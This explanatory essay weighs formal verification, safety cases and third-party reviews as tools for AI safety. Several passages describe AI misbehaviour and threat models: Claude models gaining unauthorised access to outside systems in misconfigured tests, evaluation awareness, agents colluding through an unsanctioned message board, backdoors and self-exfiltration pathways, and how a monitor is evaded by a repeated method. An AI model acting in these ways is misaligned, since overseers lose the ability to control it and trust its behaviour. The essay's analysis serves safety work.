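Developers know a language model's own dynamics exactly. The state is the text so far. At each step, the model computes from that text a probability for each possible next token, and the software draws one and adds it to the text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500,000 possible texts of 100,000 tokens, whereas a grid for the 13-variable quadrotor would have about 10²⁶ points.

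The dynamics outside the computer are a bigger problem. If an agent emails a supplier, what happens next depends on the supplier, and nobody has equations for that. An engineer could treat the supplier as a disturbance, but if the supplier might do anything, almost any email could lead to disaster, and the analysis would classify everything as unsafe.

The car's unsafe set was z ≤ 0, but there is no such formula for dangerous advice to a biologist. A developer can train a classifier to recognise dangerous answers and define the unsafe set as the answers it flags. That set is formal, but a proof about it would inherit every mistake the classifier makes.

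Network layers pass the test for self-contained pieces, but this doesn't help much because the properties people care about don't correspond to individual layers. For example, nobody has found a self-contained group of neurons that determines whether a model will deceive its user, so nobody can rule out deception by verifying only part of the network.

Interfaces are easier to specify, but developers often assume them without enforcing them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which the company's Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests of their hacking ability. The test instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the open internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents in a search of about 141,000 transcripts.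 The fourth was in transcripts with internet access that this search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. Any safety analysis that assumed these tests were isolated would have been unsound, even if the rest of it had been proved.

Testing is the usual substitute for proof, and it can either overestimate or underestimate safety. The statistical guarantee for learned controllers holds only if the test cases resemble real use. A model that can tell a test from real use may pass every test and then behave differently, so the guarantee gives no bound for such a model. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed an Anthropic report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March. It warned that such *evaluation awareness* might weaken Anthropic's assessment of the model's alignment (whether the model pursues the goals its developers intended).

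### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want developers to build the missing items. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) describes a family of approaches with three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI and its environment behave, and a *safety specification* defines what is acceptable. A *verifier* then produces a guarantee that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation rather than a promise of perfect safety.

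The braking car fits this description. Its equations of motion are the world model, "the gap never reaches zero" is the specification, and the solver is the verifier. Dalrymple and colleagues also want the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, to over-approximate those effects so that errors fall on the safe side. The model doesn't need to be complete. The car's model, for example, used a range for how hard the car might brake instead of modelling tyre chemistry.

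Much of the approach's appeal is that an untrusted AI can search for a proof, as long as a small, trusted program checks the result. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, a May 2026 plan for a British research programme, hopes to use this for systems with neural controllers. A second network would learn a certificate, such as a function that proves the controller keeps a power grid stable, and the trusted program would check that it is valid. Checking a learned certificate can be slow, though, as CARe's proofs for a tiny network showed.

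The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder, began the programme with a larger goal. In early 2024, it planned to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. It hoped this would build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only through a verifiable "gatekeeper".

The programme has since changed direction. According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), frontier models had improved so quickly that building better tools for them made more sense than training specialised models. ARIA moved £18 million from training to tools and cancelled the technical area meant to develop a general-purpose Safeguarded AI workflow. Ammann, who took over from Dalrymple as director, also thinks timely international agreement on a gatekeeper is less likely than before. The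 programme, which is due to end in late 2027, now focuses first on cybersecurity.

ARIA still wants proofs, but mostly about things that AI makes or controls. One design in Ammann's plan has a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller, with a certificate for how the three behave together. A reachable tube already makes such a certificate possible for the car, even if the main controller is a neural network. Nobody has a comparable tube for an agent that writes research code, because that would require knowing which drafts lead to irreversible harm.

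### Objections and replies

Dickson criticizes the world model in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He argues that physics, chemistry and biology lack anything like complete symbolic rules, and that even with such rules, it would be very hard to get accurate enough data about the starting conditions. He adds that engineers have known about these limits for decades.

Over-approximation partly answers this objection. An engineer can bound a car's braking without a complete theory of tyres, and can measure its speed to within a known error. The objection is much stronger where no one can give even a rough bound. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, considers a proposal that would depend on predicting what biological molecules do. The speaker says this prediction would take "a thousand years of progress in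 microbiology" because researchers don't know what much of the RNA in the human body does. An over-approximation that allowed for everything unknown would rule out nearly every molecule.

One of the advocates Dickson criticises replied under the post that engineers can design systems so that their safety is verifiable. The halting problem shows that no method can check every possible program, but engineers can choose to build programs that can be checked. The advocate also predicted that AI would prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026, opening the way to safety applications. Another commenter was enthusiastic about attaching proofs to code but found the proposals "wildly unrealistic". A proof attached to a C program can rule out a particular vulnerability, which is a much narrower guarantee than ruling out harm in the world.

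The prediction about theorem proving came true. Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, in a form that Lean can check. But the Riemann hypothesis had been stated precisely since the nineteenth century. "This AI will do no serious harm" has no precise mathematical statement, and a better prover doesn't change that. Progress since 2024 has therefore removed one of the advocates' obstacles, but not the main one Dickson raised.

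Young raises a different objection in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, arguing that specifying correct behaviour through software, data and rules faces fundamental limits, and that even simplified forms of "semantic self-verification" are NP-complete. NP-completeness alone shouldn't be too discouraging, because verifying a ReLU network is also NP-complete and α,β-CROWN still solves most of the competition's problems.

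Another option is to replace the network with something easier to verify. *Provably Safe AI*, another FAR.AI talk, describes an automated method that extracts the algorithm a small network has learned and writes it as a Python program. The researchers then used Dafny, a language for writing verified software, to prove that the program adds numbers correctly, including numbers outside the training data. The speaker calls this a toy example. The proof covers the extracted program, so a user who wants the guarantee has to run that program instead of the network.

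The same speaker proposes banning artificial general intelligence that lacks quantitative safety bounds, as governments do with drugs. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* doubts that verified tools meant to replace generally capable AI could compete with it. These positions are more compatible than they seem, because a ban would matter most if safer systems can't win in the market. But a ban would also require many governments to agree, which Ammann now considers less likely.

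### Verifying the software around the model

Both sides broadly support using AI to write verified software. This avoids the hardest part of the problem, because engineers can prove properties of the software without assuming anything about the model that wrote it.

Suppose an agent pays a company's bills, and the company wants to limit payments to £1,000 a day. A small program between the agent and the bank keeps a running total for the day and rejects any payment that would exceed the limit. An engineer can prove that the total never exceeds £1,000, whatever the agent requests. This proof treats the agent's request as a missing variable, and so as a disturbance that can take any possible value. In the vehicle example, this method made the unsafe margin grow without limit. Here it has almost no such drawback, because the program blocks a payment over the limit regardless of why the agent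 requested it.

The proof covers only the total, so the agent can still send £1,000 a day to a fraudster. A rule against that would need a formal definition of fraud.

Splitting the payment program carelessly can also destroy the guarantee. Suppose the company runs two copies to handle more requests, and the total so far is £900. Both copies read the total, both receive a request for £100, and both approve it. Each copy stayed within the £1,000 limit based on the total it had read, but the company has now paid £1,100. The two baskets failed in the same way, because each subsystem relied on the whole of something they had to share. The solution is to let only one component approve payments and update the total.

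Verified software can withstand determined attackers. Ammann cites HACMS, a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA, in which systems with verified components held up against sustained attacks by security testers. The systems included a manned helicopter, and the components included seL4, a small operating system core that isolates programs from one another. However, the effort needed for proofs scaled poorly with the size of the system.

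AI is now lowering the cost of verification. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic used Claude to shorten the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Lean checks every step, so no one has to read 17.4 million lines, which would be impossible. Claude Code's proofs for Vin and colleagues' drone, which took a few minutes, are more direct evidence that AI-written proofs also work for engineering. Neither example is a large verified operating system, so it isn't yet clear how far the cost of verifying big software projects will fall.

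The amount of unverified software is also growing. Ammann mentions that Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own, a job that would have taken human engineers an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. If AI writes both the code and the proofs, people mainly have to check the specifications and assumptions. They also have to confirm that the proof applies to the running program, not an earlier version.

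Chip designers formally verify smaller parts of a design and test the whole with randomised simulation. In one case, engineers split the verification of a double-precision division circuit into pieces and proved the circuit correct in 7.5 hours of computing. A similar mix of proof and testing might work for AI. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists sandboxes, security for the model's weights, reviews of code changes and blocking classifiers among the measures that limit its models inside the company. Sandboxes and access controls are ordinary software, so engineers could in principle prove that they work as specified. The classifiers are learned, and reviewing code takes judgement, so the company has to rely on testing for those.

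### Teams of agents

Suppose one agent can read a customer database but has no internet access, and another can send emails but can't read the database. Neither can leak customer data on its own. If both can use the same folder, the first can save the data there and the second can email it.

An engineer can find this leak by drawing an arrow for each channel that can carry information and checking whether any path leads from the database to the internet. This is a true reachability problem, and the graph is small enough to solve it exactly. Treating every arrow as open over-approximates the real flow of information, so the check is sound if the diagram contains every channel.

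With many agents, listing the channels between them becomes the hard part. A team of 1,200 has 719,400 pairs, and any shared file, log or website could connect them. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unsanctioned message board during the July 2026 attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. An agent-by-agent safety analysis would have wrongly assumed that those agents were independent.

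Using probabilities doesn't avoid this problem. The union bound can add up the agents' failure rates, but each rate has to describe an agent working in the team. If the developer measured the rates on agents working alone, they may not hold in the team, because messages from other agents change the inputs, as darker images did for the taxiing network.

Control theorists have ways to combine guarantees for interacting components. Ammann's reading list includes an April 2026 paper by Capucci and Myers on combining Lyapunov functions through assume-guarantee reasoning. A Lyapunov function is a measure, rather like energy, that falls as a system settles, and engineers can use one to prove stability. To apply this to language model agents, someone would first have to find a quantity that measures how close a team is to causing harm, and show how each agent's actions change it. For now, the comparison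 between a team of agents and a set of coupled machines is only an analogy. Engineers can specify and verify the channels between agents, but they have to assume that the agents could send anything through them.

### Safety cases

Companies that deploy frontier models need some basis for deciding that a model is safe enough. A *safety case* is a structured argument that divides the claim "this system is safe enough" into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. This is only analogous to decomposing a system into subsystems, because no theorem guarantees that the smaller claims together imply the larger one.

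Anthropic's 186-page report from August 2026 is one example. It covers models the company had by July 15, 2026, including one it used only internally. In one section, Anthropic assesses whether a misaligned model could use its access within an organisation to cause a catastrophe, considering eight pathways such as leaving backdoors in code for a later model or copying itself to outside computers. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report: Reading It For The Cybers* (2026) notes that Anthropic rated the overall risk "low", up from "very low" in its previous report.

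The argument separates three kinds of misalignment. For the kind Anthropic already knows about, the claim is that the expected harm is low and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. The claims are similar for severe, unnoticed misalignment that appears only in particular contexts. For severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects a model's behaviour in all contexts, the claim is only that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe, so the argument depends mostly on such misalignment being very unlikely.

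Probability theory has rules for recombining claims like these. The sum of the risks from separate pathways is never lower than the total risk if the list of pathways is complete. Anthropic's Claim 7 is that its threat modelling is sufficient. The main support for this is that the company looked hard for other pathways and didn't find any. Nobody can prove such a list complete, because there is no formal space of possible events to search.

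Lists of cases can have gaps. Anthropic's February 2026 report argued that its models posed little risk of catastrophe through automating AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that the argument overlooked an intermediate case, in which AI greatly speeds up research but can't yet automate all of it. METR accepted the report's conclusion because of other evidence, but considered the report's own evidence inadequate. Part of that evidence was a survey, and METR's research had shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

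An analysis can also multiply probabilities along a chain of events, as long as each probability takes the earlier events into account. For reversible harm, Anthropic's chain is roughly that a misaligned model would probably try many times, many of the attempts would happen where the company monitors, monitoring would catch at least one, and the company would then stop the harm. If the monitor has a 10 percent chance of catching each of 30 independent attempts, it has a 96 percent chance of catching at least one. But if the monitor can recognise only 10 percent of the possible methods and the model uses the same method every time, the chance stays at 10 percent.

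The second link in that chain has already failed at least once. The report also describes a case of unmonitored agents with unrestricted access to sensitive resources, according to Mowshowitz's commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*. In the report's section on chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers that had gone unnoticed for eleven months. In both cases, a protection that a safety argument might rely on was missing for a time.

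A similar problem affects the claim that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, which is supported by four subclaims. Two conclude that such misalignment is "unlikely" and two that it is "somewhat unlikely". Four weak pieces of evidence can justify a strong conclusion if they are independent. If each one halves the odds, together they divide the odds by 16, but if all four rest on the same observation, they halve the odds only once. These subclaims overlap because several depend on Anthropic's Claim 1, that its models are unlikely to have strong *covert capabilities*, the ability to evade the company's oversight on purpose. If Claim 1 is wrong, earlier models' clean record and a clean alignment assessment could both result from models successfully hiding their misalignment.

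### What METR accepted

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. They based this mainly on the limits of the models' capabilities, and gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. Their reasons are closest to the report's Claim 1 and give much less support to its claims that misalignment is unlikely or that safeguards would contain it.

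They also found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. The second criticism is more serious for anyone who wants errors to fall on the safe side. A method that would report low risk regardless of the actual risk provides no evidence that the risk is low, even when the report is correct.

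Jurkovic and colleagues saw examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version of its report, which led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Their review was fairly lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company had the right to veto publication, although it made no redactions.

METR had far more access for its second review, which covered the August report's section on automated research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR again agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

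In both reviews, METR accepted the conclusion about the whole system without accepting every piece of the argument for it. A proof with one failed step leaves its conclusion unproved, but METR's approach is reasonable when outside evidence supports the same conclusion. Relying on that evidence also makes the October conclusion short-lived. A bound on a car's braking holds until someone changes the car or the road, whereas developers are working to remove the capability limits METR relied on. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) favours assessing a whole company at regular intervals over judging a single model at its release, which would at least show when an argument of this kind no longer holds.
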